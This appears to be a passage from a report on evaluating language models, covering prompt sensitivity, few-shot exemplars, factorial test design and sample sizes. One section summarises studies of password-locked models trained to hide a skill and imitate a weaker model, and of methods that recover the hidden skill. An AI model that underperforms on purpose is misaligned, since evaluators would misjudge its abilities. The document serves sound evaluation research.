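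*Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) concludes that examples mainly help strong models with the format of their answers, so an evaluator can't assume that adding examples always brings a score closer to a model's capability. For standard reasoning tests, Yandex chose worked examples that gave consistently strong results across several models. It used none for harder problems, because examples can restrict how long a model reasons.

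### Stable averages and changed answers

Adding text to a prompt can change many answers while the average score hardly moves. In July 2026, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of questions from four benchmarks. They asked each question 20 times without the extra text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts. For question *i*, the change in accuracy and the average instability over *N* questions are

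$$\Delta_i=\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}s_{ij}-s_{i0}\qquad\qquad \text{instability}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\Delta_i|$$

where *s*ᵢ₀ is the chance of a correct answer without extra text, *s*ᵢⱼ is the chance with text *j*, and *M* is the number of texts. If accuracy rises by 40 points on one question, falls by 40 on another and stays the same on two more, the average change is zero but the instability is 20 points.

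These are some of the results on MMLU-Pro. The last column gives each model's average loss on the tenth of questions where it lost the most.

| Model | Accuracy without text | Average change | Instability | Loss on worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.0% | 0.0 | 4.3 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
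| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

Random variation would produce some apparent instability. If a model has a 50% chance of getting a question right, its scores on two sets of 20 attempts will differ by about 13 percentage points on average, even if nothing has changed. Zhang's team estimated this effect by comparing random samples of the answers given without extra text, and subtracted it from the figures above.

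The affected questions differed from model to model, so an evaluator could not just remove them from the test. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between changes in pairs of models averaged 0.00. Even ten tokens of nonsense had some effect. Letting GPT-5.4 reason briefly sharply reduced the instability but did not eliminate it.

The result most relevant to few-shot prompts is that instability was higher when the prompt contained 20 earlier turns in which the model had answered unrelated questions from the same benchmark than when it contained made-up words, random tokens or web pages. The researchers suggest that these turns had a larger effect because they closely resembled the test. Few-shot examples also resemble the test, so they can change individual answers even if the model infers nothing from them about the author's ability. They could also restore accuracy on some questions and lower it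 on others, leaving the average close to what the role alone produces.

### Models trained to hide a skill

Greenblatt and colleagues tested how often elicitation misses a skill by building models whose skills they knew. They trained each model to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and had about 7 billion parameters. The main tasks were programming, maths, criticising faulty code, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects.

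Fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, while MMLU took a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually helped with others, even when each had its own password. When the researchers had no good solutions but could grade the model's answers, reinforcement learning often worked. It failed when the model's visible answers were so poor that it had almost no correct ones to learn from.

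The quality of the solutions affected how well the locked models performed after training. Models trained on answers from the weaker Llama 7B did better than Llama 7B but worse than they themselves did with the password. The researchers say this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's evaluation of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

The researchers trained the model to answer MMLU questions like a weak model unless the prompt contained the password, even though every prompt included one correctly answered question. They report that few-shot prompting was sometimes not enough to close the performance gap on this test, whereas fine-tuning usually was. A model can therefore learn to perform below its ability despite a correct example, at least when there is only one. An evaluator who adds correct examples and sees no improvement can't conclude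 that the model lacks the skill.

Later researchers regard password-locked models as a fairly easy test of elicitation. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that other work has recovered these models' hidden skills by prompting and further training, so success with them is weak evidence about harder cases. It adds that a model built for such tests must still have the skill, because elicitation can't recover what training has destroyed. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that skills may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from a model that underperforms deliberately.

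### Crossing role and exemplars

A factorial test, which tries every combination of the factors' levels, could measure the effects of role and exemplars on the same model. The role would be absent, novice or expert, and the prompt would contain no exemplars, five correct ones or five wrong ones. Each of these nine combinations would run with and without a retrieved page that explains the method but does not answer the test questions, making 18 conditions. The table shows invented accuracies for the fraction questions.

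| Role | Page | No exemplars | Correct exemplars | Wrong exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Novice | No | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Expert | No | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| None | Yes | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Novice | Yes | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Expert | Yes | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.90 |

An evaluator who ran only the novice role with wrong exemplars would report 0.52 for a model that can score at least 0.91 without the page. Adding the page raises accuracy by 12 points under the novice role but by only 2 points with no role, so in this example the page mostly weakens the role's effect and gives the model little new information.

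The 0.85 for the novice role with correct exemplars doesn't reveal its own cause. Three different models could produce it:

| What raises accuracy | Novice role alone | With correct exemplars | With wrong exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level of the exemplars | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| The trained default | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The presence of any exemplar | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Comparing correct with wrong exemplars under the novice role separates the effect of the exemplars from that of the trained default. The default favours the right answer equally in both conditions, so it can't explain the 33-point difference in the first row. In the second row the difference is 1 point, and the score is already 0.85 with no exemplars. The difference is also small in the third row, but accuracy rises by more than 20 points with either kind of exemplar.

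Wrong exemplars also lower accuracy when the model has no role, by 6 points compared with correct ones. This gap could be smaller than the one under the novice role only because the model starts near the top of the scale. Converting accuracy to log-odds helps check this, and gives a gap of 1.65 under the novice role and 0.54 without a role. In this example, then, the exemplars have more influence when the role is present.

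The evaluator should run the test with reasoning on and off. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) measures a task description by the number of demonstrations that would reduce a predictor's error by the same amount. In one of the paper's regression problems, a precise and reliable description is worth about 106 demonstrations to an ideal predictor that has seen no demonstrations. If there is a 10% chance that the description belongs to a different task, it is worth fewer than five.

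Without reasoning, the language models tested underused very precise descriptions. With reasoning, most came close to the ideal, and the three that were also tested with demonstrations contradicting the description relied on it less. A role is a much vaguer kind of description, but if the same pattern holds for roles, reasoning could make a novice role more effective on its own and less effective when the examples are expert-level.

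The number of questions depends on which difference matters. Suppose the evaluator wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.60 to 0.70, at the usual 5% significance level. With separate questions for each condition, the number needed per condition is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}=\frac{7.84\times 0.45}{0.01}\approx 353$$

Using the same questions in both conditions usually takes fewer. If ψ is the share of questions whose result changes in either direction and δ is the difference in accuracy, the formula becomes

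$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(\psi-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

If 15% of answers change from wrong to right and 5% from right to wrong, ψ is 0.20 and the test needs about 149 questions. If unrelated instability changes another 5% in each direction, the net difference is still ten percentage points, but the test needs about 227 questions. The changes that Zhang and colleagues found therefore increase the number of questions a test needs, even when they cancel out in the average.

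The 18 conditions allow 153 pairwise comparisons, so some would look significant by chance. The evaluator should choose a few comparisons in advance. With four planned comparisons and a stricter threshold to match, the number of questions needed rises from 149 to about 212. Repeating questions reduces the noise in each question's score, but it can't make up for a small or unrepresentative set of questions.
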